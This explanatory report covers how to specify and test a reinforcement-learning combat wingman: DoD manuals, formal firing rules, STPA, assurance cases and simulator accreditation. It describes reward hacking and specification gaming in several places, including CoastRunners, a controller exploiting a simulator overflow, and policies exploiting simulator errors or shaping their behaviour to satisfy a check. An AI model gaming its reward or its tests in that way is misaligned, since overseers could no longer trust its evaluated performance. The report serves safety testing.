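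The manual may soon be revised. In March 2026 DOT&E, which is responsible for it, committed to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy and manuals, and officials told GAO that they planned to revise weapon testing policies by the end of the year. However, the recommendations they were responding to concern involving testers earlier, testing in repeated cycles, and digital twins (computer models kept matched to a physical system), so the Pentagon could carry out all of them without changing paragraph 1.1.b. The office may also struggle to write the missing procedures, since GAO found in June that DOT&E's remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.

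The manual currently covers only half of the wingman, although it also tells testers to consider every model in a system and the models' combined results. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems does not list reinforcement learning among its exclusions, but it is only advisory.

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes a Barrier Removal Board, created in January, that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. Statute requires operational testing of large programs before full-rate production, but only the manual requires an independent test set, so the board could presumably waive the test set.

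### Why a dataset cannot test the policy

Suppose the testers tried the dataset method on the policy anyway. They record thousands of moments from simulated engagements, ask experienced pilots for the right action at each, and find that the policy agrees 99 percent of the time. That sounds excellent. But at ten decisions a second, 20 seconds of combat contain 200 decisions, and if errors strike independently, the chance of getting through without one is

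$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13.$$

To have a 99 percent chance of an error-free engagement, the policy would need to be right 99.995 percent of the time, or wrong about once in 20,000 decisions.

The 13 percent figure is unreliable because the errors are not independent. Two decisions a tenth of a second apart come from almost the same state, so a policy that is wrong at one is probably wrong at the next. At one extreme, all the errors might fall in 1 percent of engagements, where every decision is wrong, leaving the other 99 percent error-free. At the other, the policy might make exactly two errors in every engagement, leaving none error-free. Both policies score 99 percent per decision, so that score is compatible with any rate of error-free engagements from 0 to 99 percent.

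One error can also lead to more. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), for programs that learn by copying an expert. Such a program has practised only on situations that the expert got into, so its first mistake may put it in an unfamiliar situation, where it makes another. In the worst case, a program that is 99 percent accurate in the expert's situations gets everything wrong after its first mistake. Over 200 decisions, it then makes about 114 errors on average, compared with 2 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes. A policy trained by reinforcement learning is partly protected because it has experienced the consequences of its own mistakes in the simulator, but the dataset score does not measure whether it learned to recover from them.

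A policy may disagree with the pilots because it has found a better tactic, and scoring it against their answers would count that as an error. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, DARPA's 2020 contest between simulated dogfighters, the winning program relied on head-on gun attacks that pilots avoid in training, so this scoring would have marked it down for them.

Another defect of recordings is that the enemy in them cannot react to the policy. If the policy turns left where the recorded aircraft turned right, the recorded enemy still responds to the right turn, and the rest of the data describe a different fight. Testers can only find out what the enemy would have done by running the engagement with an opponent that reacts.

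### What to write instead

The guidebook on autonomous systems describes requirements for autonomous behaviour as often "incomplete, inconsistent, subjective, untestable, or poorly defined". Its companion, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), urges programs to involve testers early, write testable requirements, and supplement physical tests with formal methods, which check a system mathematically against a precise specification. A new program would also be working within an unfamiliar process, because the Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced the previous system for setting military requirements on 15 January 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* of DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university.

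Nobody can specify the right action for every state, so the program has to specify the conditions in which the policy may act, what it must never do, and the results it must achieve.

The conditions form the operating envelope. For the wingman, they might be an altitude of 1,500 to 12,000 metres, no more than eight tracks, a working radar, and messages from the crewed fighter less than two seconds old, all of which the aircraft can measure in flight. An enemy using known tactics would be a more relevant condition than any of these, but the aircraft has no instrument that could detect when it no longer holds. The envelope should also restrict combinations, because training may have covered low altitude, little fuel and eight opposing aircraft separately but never all three at once.

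The program must also decide what the wingman does when it leaves the envelope. Turning for home is a sensible default unless the wingman has a missile in the air that still needs guidance. Continuing to guide the missile would mean fighting in conditions nobody approved, but if the wingman stops, the missile may go after whatever its own seeker finds.

### A rule of engagement as a formula

Hard limits are the things the policy must never do, and a computer should be able to check them. Take a plausible rule of engagement: fire only at aircraft positively identified as hostile, inside the assigned area and time window, and not close to friendly aircraft. For every track $i$ and every moment $t$, the program could write it as

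$$\text{fire}_i(t) \Rightarrow \Big(\min_{t-5\le s\le t} c_i(s) \ge 0.95\Big) \wedge \big(x_i(t)\in A\big) \wedge \big(t_0\le t\le t_1\big) \wedge \big(d_i(t)\ge 5\big).$$

The arrow means "only if" and each $\wedge$ means "and". $c_i$ is the recogniser's confidence that the track is hostile, $x_i$ is the track's position, $A$ is the assigned area, $t_0$ and $t_1$ are the start and end of the time window, and $d_i$ is the distance in kilometres from the track to the nearest friendly aircraft. Time is in seconds, so the first condition requires confidence of at least 0.95 throughout the five seconds before the shot.

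If the confidence is 0.98 at the moment of firing but fell to 0.93 three seconds earlier, the shot breaks the rule. A human observer would very likely miss this, but a short program could find it in the logs of a million simulated engagements. The program could also record how close each permitted shot came to breaking the rule, to help testers decide where to look next.

To write the formula, the developers have to make choices that the English sentence leaves open, such as which number stands for "positively identified". A network that reports a confidence of 0.95 is not necessarily right 95 percent of the time. Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that modern image classifiers tend to be overconfident, so the developers would have to compare the recogniser's confidence with how often it is right and correct the confidence to match.

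The five-kilometre limit doesn't account for how far aircraft move while the missile is in flight. If the missile takes 30 seconds to arrive, two aircraft flying towards each other at 300 metres a second each will close 18 kilometres, so a friendly aircraft well outside the limit at launch could be next to the target at impact. Raising the limit to 20 kilometres would fix this but would also forbid most shots in a crowded fight. The program could instead base the limit on where the friendly aircraft can get to before impact, or accept some of the risk. Somebody with authority over the rules of engagement should make that choice, rather than the engineer who enters the limit.

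The formula also depends on the recogniser's label, so if the recogniser is confidently wrong, the wingman can shoot down an airliner and still satisfy the formula. In a simulator, testers know what each aircraft really is, so they can add a second check that every target was truly hostile. The wingman could not run this check in flight because it would not have that knowledge. A shot that breaks the firing rule is the policy's error, but if a shot obeys the rule and still hits the wrong aircraft, the fault lies in the recogniser or in the rule itself.

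Some rules are hard to write as formulas. American forces may attack an aircraft that shows "hostile intent", and pilots judge that from context, such as where the aircraft came from, whether it answered the radio, and what happened nearby that morning. A formula based on speed and heading would be a poor substitute. It is safer to leave such judgements to the commander and restrict the wingman to targets that do not require them.

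### Measuring the mission

A policy that never fires obeys the firing rule perfectly, so the program also needs requirements for results, such as how often the crewed fighter survives, how many hostile aircraft get past, and how many missiles the wingman uses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review, notes that the Pentagon's January strategy calls for this type of metric, to show how new AI affects the mission.

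A win rate means little without a list of opponents. Suppose the wingman wins 95 percent of engagements against pilots who attack directly and 40 percent against pilots who retreat and lure it forward. If nine in ten simulated opponents attack directly, it wins 89.5 percent overall, but if only half do, it wins 67.5 percent. A program that needed an 85 percent score could therefore pass by choosing its opponents, without improving the weapon.

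The enemy would not keep to the testers' mix either. Once its pilots noticed that luring worked, they would all do it, and the win rate would drop towards 40 percent. For a weapon that faces a thinking opponent, a minimum score against each type of opponent is a better requirement than an average. To set a realistic minimum, the program could require the wingman to do at least as well against each type as a crewed fighter, or as a hand-written policy in the same aircraft. Even then, the testers can include only the tactics they have thought of.

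### Rewards and requirements

A learned policy needs requirements separate from its reward, because a requirement is a standard that the finished weapon either meets or fails. Developers reward the policy for what they want, but the policy can maximise that reward by doing worse on one aim to do better on another.

Take the earlier example, with 1 point for shooting down a hostile aircraft and a deduction of 0.2 for each missile, and add a penalty of 5 points for hitting anyone else. If a track is hostile with probability $p$ and the missile always hits, firing is worth

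$$p - 5(1-p) - 0.2$$

points on average. This is positive whenever $p$ is above about 0.87, so training pushes the policy to fire even when there is a 12 percent chance that the target is not hostile. A penalty of 100 raises the threshold to about 0.992. No finite penalty raises it to 1. A very large penalty also has a cost in training, because the policy's early shots are close to random, and after enough heavy penalties it may settle on never firing at all.

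The penalty works only if the simulator reproduces the recogniser's mistakes. If every label in the simulator is correct, a policy that shoots only at tracks labelled hostile never incurs the penalty. The policy then learns to rely on labels completely, whether the penalty is set at 5 or 5 million.

Systems sometimes find ways to earn reward that their developers never intended. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20 percent more than human players on average without ever finishing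 the race. A separate requirement to finish would have exposed the problem on the first run, even though the reward curve would have looked good throughout.

A more famous story, about a weapon, is not evidence, because the officer who told it later said that he had misspoken and that it was a thought experiment. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference in 2023 about a simulated drone that killed its operator for keeping it from earning points.

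Developers should try putting the requirements into the reward, for example by penalising every shot that breaks the firing rule, because this is likely to reduce violations. However, it also gives the policy an incentive to satisfy the formula by any available route. The wingman's movements determine the angle from which its sensors see a target. If the recogniser tends to be overconfident about aircraft seen from behind, training could favour approaches from behind, because confidence reaches 0.95 sooner there. The wingman would then see more targets from angles where the recogniser is overconfident, and the recogniser's score on the independent test set, which has an ordinary mix of angles, would no longer describe its performance in the aircraft.

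Testers can guard against this by withholding some of their measures and opponents from the developers, as they do with the recogniser's independent test set. They should also have a document for the policy that serves the same purpose as the data card. Because the policy's training data came from a simulator, the document would have to record the simulator's version, the opponents, the starting positions, the error rates of the simulated sensors and the full reward.

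### Finding the hazards

The firing rule covers an obvious danger. The guidebook on autonomous systems includes a method for finding less obvious ones, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it because many accidents happen when every component works as designed. Analysts using older methods mostly start from a broken part and trace the consequences. With STPA, they treat an accident as a failure of control and look for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances.

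The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as the death of a friendly pilot, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a missile in flight towards a friendly aircraft. Next they draw the control structure: who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. In the wingman's case, the commander sends an area and a time window to the policy, the policy sends commands to the aircraft and its missiles, and the radar, tracker and recogniser send information back. The analysts then take each command in turn and ask how it could be unsafe. *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, gives four ways:

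| How a command can be unsafe | Example from the wingman |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The policy holds fire while an enemy shoots at the crewed fighter |
| Giving it causes a hazard | The policy fires at a friendly aircraft |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The policy fires just after the commander has called off the attack |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The wingman stops guiding a missile before the missile's own seeker has found the target |

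Finally, they work out how each of these could happen. The policy might fire at a friendly aircraft because the recogniser mislabelled it, or because a friendly and a hostile aircraft crossed paths and the tracker swapped their labels. In the second case, the recogniser labelled both aircraft correctly, the tracker performed within its specification, and the policy followed the firing rule, so testing each component alone would find nothing wrong. The program could then add a limit, such as no firing for ten seconds after two tracks cross, and the testers could add crossing tracks to their simulated engagements.

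STPA is less useful for explaining why a learned policy would give a dangerous command. When the controller is a person or hand-written software, analysts can examine how it assesses the situation and chooses a command. For a neural network, they can list the dangerous commands and misleading inputs, but they need testing to find the circumstances in which it would give such a command with correct inputs. The method also doesn't estimate probabilities, and a team using it can overlook a hazard. Still, most programs start with less than the list of limits and test cases it produces.

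### Arguing that the weapon is acceptable

By this stage the program would have test scores, logs, formulas and a list of hazards, and none of them alone shows that the wingman is fit for use. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects them. It starts with a claim about the whole system, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. The guidebook recommends the practice. Suppose the main claim is that, inside its operating envelope, the wingman will fire at a non-hostile aircraft less than once in 10,000 engagements. A short version of the case might look like this:

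| Supporting claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The recogniser seldom labels a non-hostile aircraft hostile | Precision and recall on the independent test set | The policy may approach from angles that are rare in the set |
| The policy fires only when the firing rule allows | Logs of simulated engagements, checked with the formula | The dangerous situations may be too rare to have come up |
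| If the policy breaks the rule, a separate monitor blocks the shot | Tests and inspection of the monitor's hand-written code | The monitor relies on the same labels as the policy |
| Simulated engagements resemble real ones | Comparisons with flight tests | Nobody can safely fly the worst cases |

An author writing the entry about the monitor can easily underestimate the rate of wrongful shots. Suppose that the recogniser, the policy and the monitor each fail once in 100 relevant cases. The true rate of wrongful shots could be close to one in 100, because a failure of the recogniser alone can cause one. When the recogniser is confidently wrong, the policy can fire without breaking the rule, and the monitor has nothing to block. Multiplying the three failure rates would wrongly give one in a million. A reviewer can spot this error when the whole argument is written down in one place, whereas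 three separate reports of the same evidence would each look reassuring.

Critics object that assurance cases are written to persuade. The developer usually prepares the case, wants approval, and chooses which evidence to include. Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence of safety and explain away evidence against it. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in STPA.

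In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The year before, its manufacturer had completed a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In his account, the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway and treated the case as paperwork. They missed the design flaw that probably caused the fire. A new learned weapon has no long service record, but a few million successful simulated engagements might make people similarly complacent.

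The objection is strong against a case that only its authors have examined, but weaker against the format itself, because test reports with no stated argument can mislead just as badly and are harder to challenge. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose a partial remedy, requiring authors to record the reasons for doubting each claim and show how they resolved those doubts. The right-hand column of the table records reasons for doubt but not how they were resolved, and it would be more convincing if somebody outside the program had filled it in.

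The Pentagon may not have enough people for that job. Eisner reports that four of the ten project officials GAO surveyed said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible AI tenets. Officials also wanted more access to staff who knew the guidelines. In February 2026, the division that helps manage education on the guidelines had three of the ten people it was authorized to hire.

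## Accrediting the simulator

Most of the evidence in the wingman's assurance case would come from simulated engagements. Before testers can use those results in place of live ones, someone with authority has to accept the simulator for that purpose. The Pentagon calls this decision accreditation. The procedure suits simulators that only predict how a weapon will perform. But the wingman's policy also learned its tactics in a simulator, and training rewards a policy for finding situations where the simulator's errors help it.

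### From intended use to signature

Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024), engineers verify a simulator by checking that it matches its developer's description and specifications. They validate it by measuring how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. If both the specification and the code leave out wind, the simulator can pass the first check but fail the second, because its missiles will not fly like real ones.

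*DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) sets out the steps for accrediting simulators that supply operational or live fire test results. It covers the wingman because, unlike Manual 5000.101, it does not exclude reinforcement learning.

The program first states the simulator's intended use, including what problem it will address, how testers will run it and what kind of output they will take. A usable statement might be "estimating the share of the wingman's shots that hit, against two named types of enemy fighter, between 1,500 and 12,000 metres, from automated engagements". "Supporting the evaluation of the wingman" would be too vague to check.

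The next step is to set the acceptance criteria, including how much uncertainty is tolerable. For the wingman, the simulated hit rate might have to be within 0.1 of the real one. The operational test agency writes the criteria into an accreditation plan at the start, which makes it harder to choose a tolerance later to fit the error.

The criteria then determine what real-world data the program needs. The validation plan lists the quantities to compare, the conditions to vary and how much of the operating envelope the live data will cover. Testers may not validate a simulator with data that its developers used to create, fit or train it. A missile model fitted to 30 firings will agree with those firings, so this rule serves the same purpose as the recogniser's independent test set.

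Testers measure the error by running the simulator under the same conditions as the live tests and comparing the results. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) includes methods for comparing a predicted probability with a yes-or-no outcome. For example, testers could take all the live shots that the simulator gave a 70 percent chance of hitting and check whether about 70 percent did hit. If 12 out of 20 hit, the error appears to be 10 percentage points. But with so few shots, the real hit rate could plausibly be anything from 36 to 81 percent.

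Finally, the operational test agency decides whether to accredit the simulator. It can accredit the simulator for only part of the envelope, leaving out regions with no live data. For programs that DOT&E oversees, the agency must make this decision before the simulated runs that count towards the test result, unless DOT&E grants a waiver. The record lists the simulator's version, its limitations and the authority that accepted it.

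### The Joint Simulation Environment

The best-documented precedent is the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), which the Pentagon needed to finish testing the F-35 fighter. Pilots fly in simulated cockpits at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2021), the simulator runs the aircraft's own mission software with models of other weapons and modern threats to create scenarios that the program cannot reproduce in the real world.

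The F-35's test plan required 64 trials in the simulator. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* lists 11 trials of defence against enemy aircraft, 22 of defence against cruise missiles, and 31 that combined attacks on enemy aircraft, ground targets and air defences. The trials included threats too modern to be available on open-air ranges.

The simulator was built because testers did not have the most modern enemy systems to put on a range. This also made it hard to validate, because they had no live data to compare with its models of those systems. Under Instruction 5000.61, the Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a simulator represents foreign forces accurately. Where live data are missing, Manual 5000.102 lets testers use expert review, comparisons with more detailed models, and analysis of how much the results change when the inputs do. Testers can use these methods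 to identify an implausible model, but not to establish how often an enemy's newest missile hits.

The program office had turned to the JSE in 2015, after giving up on a simulator that Lockheed Martin, the F-35's manufacturer, was building. It planned to have the JSE ready by August 2020. That month, the operational test team found that key technical problems remained, and the program office concluded that the simulator did not fully represent the F-35. A spokeswoman told Defense News that the difficulties included integrating detailed models from several outside organisations (*F-35 program not moving quick enough to get software out on time*, 2021). DOT&E recorded in its report for fiscal 2021 that the trials still had no date.

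The F-35 Executive Committee accredited the simulator, with limitations, on 1 September 2023, three years after the target date and nearly five years after formal operational testing began. The simulator still had 65 deficiencies against its requirements, some of them in the models of the F-35 and of the threats. DOT&E examined the measures taken to compensate for these deficiencies and judged that the testing would be adequate. The 64 trials then took less than three weeks, ending on 21 September.

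It is not entirely clear whose decision this was. DOT&E attributes the accreditation to the Executive Committee, while AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test centre, announced that it had finalised the accreditation itself. Manual 5000.102, issued 15 months later, gives the responsibility to the operational test agency.

Testing officials insisted on the simulator trials and told GAO in 2021 that they were not considering a waiver or postponing any of the required tests. Production continued because the delay held up only the formal decision to begin full-rate production. Factories had built more than 900 F-35s by the time the trials finished, according to Breaking Defense's *F-35 program completes key combat simulations, could pave way for full-rate production* (2023). The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, a month after DOT&E issued its classified report.

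Engineers must repeat some of this work after every major update to the aircraft. One recent version of the F-35's software first flew in December 2021. Engineers began adding the matching aircraft model to the JSE in August 2024, and DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* lists accreditation as planned for early fiscal 2027 (which began in October 2026), about five years after the first flight. A program that retrains the wingman every few months could not wait that long each time.

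The JSE already hosts exercises with uncrewed aircraft. NAVAIR's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics* describes a demonstration in which F-35 pilots used tablets to control several simulated wingmen. But the 64 trials tested aircraft flown by people who had learned to fly real aircraft. A pilot who found that missiles never missed from a certain angle would probably suspect the simulator, whereas a policy trained entirely in simulation has no other experience to compare with the simulator's behavior.

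### How training finds the simulator's mistakes

Suppose the wingman's simulator gives the correct kill probability (the chance that a shot destroys its target) in 98 percent of the states from which the wingman might fire. In the other 2 percent, it overstates the probability by 0.3. The average error, or bias, depends on how often each state comes up:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_s d(s)\,\big(\hat p(s) - p(s)\big),$$

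where $\hat p(s)$ is the simulated kill probability in state $s$, $p(s)$ is the real one, and $d(s)$ is the share of the time that the wingman spends there. If every state counts equally, the bias is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006, which would easily meet a tolerance of 0.1. If the trained policy spends 60 percent of its time in the faulty states, and fires as often there as elsewhere, the bias is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. A simulated kill probability of 0.70 would then mean 0.52 in combat, although nobody has changed the simulator.

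Training can produce such a shift without anyone intending it. Many fighter radars detect aircraft by their speed towards or away from the radar, and filter out anything that appears to move like the ground. An aircraft that crosses at right angles has almost no speed towards the radar, so the radar can filter it out too. Suppose the developers left this effect out of the simulator, so that the wingman's simulated radar keeps guiding missiles towards crossing targets. A shot at one might have a kill probability of 0.45 in the simulator and 0.15 in reality.

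With 1 point for a kill and a deduction of 0.2 for each missile, the simulator gives this shot an average reward of 0.25 points. An accurate simulator would give it −0.05. The policy will therefore learn to fire at crossing targets and to manoeuvre so that more of its targets are crossing. It will even choose such a shot over one from another angle with a true kill probability of 0.40.

Errors in the other direction do not compensate for this. Suppose the simulator understates the kill probability by 0.3 in another 2 percent of states. The two errors cancel when averaged over all states, so a validation report based on that average would show no bias. But the policy learns to avoid states where its shots seem to miss. If it never fires from them, and still spends 60 percent of its time in the states where the simulator overstates the kill probability, the bias remains 0.18.

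Random errors have a similar effect whenever someone picks the option that looks best. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this "the optimizer's curse" in a 2006 paper of that name. Suppose ten tactics each win half of real engagements, and a simulator estimates their win rates with random errors of typically 10 percentage points. On average, the tactic that looks best will appear to win about 65 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning compares far more than ten tactics, so it has more chances to find a large error.

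Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues recount an early case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers. In the 1990s, Robert Feldt designed a controller for a cable that stops landing aircraft, using not reinforcement learning but an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best-scoring candidates. The algorithm produced a controller that applied a force larger than the biggest number the simulator could store, so the simulator recorded the force as zero. The controller received a perfect score for gentle braking, although the force would have wrecked a real aircraft.

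Training does not expose every error in the simulator. A policy has to reach a faulty state before it can be rewarded for returning there, and an opponent that is also learning may stop allowing the easy shot. Experts who watch replays may notice a strange tactic, but they cannot always tell whether it is a discovery or the result of a simulator error. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, the winning program's head-on gun attacks relied on perfect knowledge of the opponent's position, which the simulator supplied but no real sensor could.

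Testing the finished policy in its training simulator would not reveal the problem either, because the error that raised its reward also raises its test score. After a million simulated engagements, the random error in an estimated kill probability of 0.70 is only about 0.0005, but the estimate is still 0.18 too high. Manual 5000.102 distinguishes these two kinds of uncertainty and notes that more samples reduce only the random kind. It forbids validating a simulator with the data used to build it, but has no rule against testing a policy in its training simulator.

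### Comparing where the policy goes

Testers should compare the simulator with reality in the states that the trained policy visits. They would freeze the weights, run perhaps 100,000 simulated engagements, record every state in which the policy fired, and choose live test points from that record.

In the radar example, 21 live shots at crossing targets would be enough to test the simulator's kill probability of 0.45. Five or fewer kills would be strong evidence against the simulator, because the chance of that result is 4 percent if 0.45 is right and 92 percent if the real figure is 0.15. But if testers spread their shots evenly across all firing states, only one in 50 would be at a crossing target, so they would need about 1,050 shots to get 21 of those.

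The manual recommends "space-filling" designs, a standard approach that spreads test points evenly across the whole range of conditions. These designs make sense when nobody knows where the weapon will operate, but they are a poor way to check the few states that a policy usually enters. The program still needs some points outside those states, since an enemy may force the policy into them.

Testers could try to correct for live shots being evenly spread by giving more weight to those that resemble the policy's own. In the example, the faulty states account for 60 percent of the policy's shots but only 2 percent of evenly spread ones, so each live shot from those states would get 30 times its original weight. Out of 100 live shots, two would then carry 60 percent of the total weight, and the estimate would depend mostly on whether those two happened to hit.

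Live missiles are expensive, but testers can check many parts of a simulator without firing one. Manual 5000.102 allows them to validate a model piece by piece, along with the connections between the pieces. To find the radar error, they would only need to fly an aircraft across the wingman's path and see whether the track disappears. They can also carry a missile on the aircraft without releasing it and record what its seeker detects.

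The manual calls for an accreditation plan at the start of the process, before the final policy exists and anyone knows which states it will steer toward. The program could reserve test flights and missiles for after the weights are frozen. It would have to justify keeping them through every earlier delay and cost overrun, without being able to say exactly what the flights are for.

If the comparison exposes an error, engineers will want to correct the simulator and train again. The new policy may then move to different states and reveal a different error. Engineers also cannot validate the corrected simulator with the live data they used to correct it, so each round requires new live data. The errors may get smaller with each round, but this is not guaranteed.

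The cycle can work for small drones. In *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Elia Kaufmann and colleagues trained a policy in simulation, flew it on a real track, and measured how its sensors and movements differed from the simulated ones. They added models of those differences to the simulator and continued training. The drone then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The races were a fresh test of the policy, as the manual's rule would require, but the researchers risked only a small drone in a crash, and it faced no enemy fire.

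Retraining for any other reason also calls for a new comparison. Even if the simulator has not changed, the old comparison describes states that the new policy may seldom visit. Instruction 5000.61 requires the accreditation record to identify the simulator's version. The program could also include the version of the policy's weights in the intended use, so that new weights would fall outside the existing accreditation until someone had checked which states they lead the aircraft into.

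### Testing in a second simulator

A separately built simulator can expose some errors in the training simulator before flight tests begin. Testers run the frozen policy in both and compare the results. If the policy's kill probability is 0.70 in the training simulator and 0.55 in the other, at least one simulator is wrong. The disagreement does not show which, but testers can find the states where the two differ most and fly those first.

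The developers must not train the policy in the second simulator. The test agency should control that simulator and reveal little about the scores, as with the recogniser's independent test set. Otherwise, the policy will start to exploit the second simulator's errors too.

The comparison misses any error that the two simulators share. Both might use the missile manufacturer's model of its own missile, or the same intelligence estimate of how an enemy radar performs. A shared estimate is likely for foreign weapons, because one agency has the final say on how to represent them. If the estimate is wrong, the policy could score equally well in both simulators and still fail in combat. Using code from two companies would not expose the error unless the companies also had different sources of information.

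The JSE would be a natural second simulator for a real program. It is too slow for training, because a policy needs millions of episodes and the people in the JSE's cockpits can fly only in real time. This slowness also makes it harder for a policy to learn the JSE's faults. But the JSE's accreditation for the F-35 would not carry over, because testing a wingman is a different intended use.

A simulator used only for training would fall outside Manual 5000.102, which covers simulators that supply test results for the record. Instruction 5000.61 is broader and requires accreditation for any simulation that supports Pentagon products, which presumably includes one that trained a weapon. If the same simulator both trains and tests the wingman, it has two intended uses. Small errors might be acceptable in training, because later tests could catch the bad tactics that result. They matter more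 in testing, where the simulator's score may be the only evidence of how the wingman performs in a situation too dangerous to fly.

### Randomising the simulator

Developers can also make errors harder to exploit by changing the simulator from one episode to the next, a technique known as domain randomisation. At the start of each episode, the software draws new values for uncertain quantities such as the missile's drag, the noise in the radar and the delay in messages. The policy then has to score well on average across many slightly different simulators:

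$$J_{\text{rand}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_{\xi}(\pi)\big],$$

where $\xi$ stands for one set of values and $J_{\xi}$ is the expected total reward in the simulator that uses them.

A tactic that depends on one particular value will now work in only some episodes. If the radar follows crossing targets in half of the episodes and loses them in the rest, the average kill probability of the crossing shot falls from 0.45 to 0.30. The shot is still worth 0.10 points after the 0.2 deduction for the missile, so the policy will keep taking it. If the radar follows crossing targets in only a tenth of episodes, the shot is worth −0.02 points, and the policy will tend to give it up. Randomising therefore helps only if episodes with the false value are rare enough in training.

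Varying the simulator's settings also cannot correct an error that nobody has thought of. If the simulator has no setting for whether the radar loses crossing targets, every episode contains the same mistake, even if the drag and the noise vary.

Developers also cannot simply randomise every parameter over a very wide range, because a policy trained on missiles that reach anywhere from half to twice the real distance will probably learn to get very close before firing, which gives up much of the weapon's advantage. OpenAI tried to address this problem in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) with automatic domain randomisation, which starts with a single setting and widens the ranges as the policy masters them. The real hand solved the hardest scrambles only 20 percent of the time, so even very extensive randomisation did not make it reliable.

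Researchers have measured the same trade-off in flight. In *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025), Robin Ferede and colleagues trained policies for two sizes of racing drone while varying the simulated drone's properties by 0, 10, 20 or 30 percent, then tested them on real drones. The policies trained without randomisation failed. More randomisation made the others more robust but slower. In *What Matters in Learning a Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?* (2024), Jiayu Chen and colleagues recommend measuring the drone's properties carefully and randomising selectively. Their policy followed its planned path with less than half the error of earlier learned controllers.

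These studies are good evidence about handling, because the researchers could repeat their flights cheaply and measure the gap between simulation and flight directly. They are weaker evidence about the wingman's tactics, because the drones carried no missiles or radar and faced no enemy. Few comparable figures for combat aircraft are public, but the teams that flew learned policies on the X-62A, a modified US Air Force F-16, also found that the aircraft behaved differently from their simulators.

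Testers can use randomisation too, and the Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems lists automatic domain randomisation among its methods for planning tests. For the wingman, testers could run the frozen policy across every value that the live data have not ruled out, and report the lowest score along with the average. If the kill probability stays between 0.65 and 0.72, the remaining uncertainty matters little. If it falls to 0.40 when the radar noise rises slightly, testers know to measure that noise next. They should include some combinations of values that were absent from training, because the policy may have learned a separate response to each combination it was trained on.

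### Mixing real and simulated parts

Live, virtual and constructive testing combines real and simulated elements. "Live" means real people operating real equipment, "virtual" means real people operating simulated equipment, and "constructive" means simulated people operating simulated equipment. The real wingman could fly over an empty range while its computer receives tracks of simulated enemy aircraft. Pilots in simulators on the ground might fly some of those aircraft, while software controls the rest. When the policy commands a shot, a computer calculates the missile's flight, so the shot endangers nobody.

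This removes several sources of error because the wingman's engine, aerodynamics, onboard computer and delays are real. A policy that exploited a fault in the simulated aircraft would lose its advantage. Testers can also safely include friendly aircraft and airliners among the simulated tracks, which they could never do with live missiles.

The simulated parts keep their errors, however. If the mixed test uses the training simulator's missile model, a kill probability that was 0.3 too high will still be 0.3 too high. The simplest way to add simulated tracks is to send them straight to the policy, but this bypasses the radar. The wingman would then follow crossing targets perfectly over the range, just as it did in training, and the test would miss the radar error even though a real radar was on board. To find the error, testers would have to feed imitation radar echoes into the receiver or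 use a real aircraft as the target.

Mixing the parts can also introduce new errors. If the position of a simulated enemy arrives 0.2 seconds late and the two aircraft are closing at 600 metres a second, the wingman will see its opponent 120 metres from where it should be. Manual 5000.102 therefore treats a mixed environment as needing accreditation in its own right. It also warns that separately accredited models can give wrong results when connected, because they may rest on different assumptions. Manual 5000.101 tells testers to concentrate on how faithfully the mixed environment represents the weapon's performance and its surroundings, but that manual does not apply to the learned policy. The manuals leave each program to recognise that its policy may have learned to exploit the environment's errors.

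## Searching simulated engagements for failures

Tests in even a perfectly accurate simulator can miss a failure if it is rare enough. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used reinforcement learning to train a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. Under the finished policy, the humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testers choosing starting positions at random would have needed more than 300,000 episodes, longer than all of training, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fall. The researchers also ran random tests on 50 versions of the policy saved during training. The humanoid never fell under 36 of them, so the tests could not distinguish between those 36.

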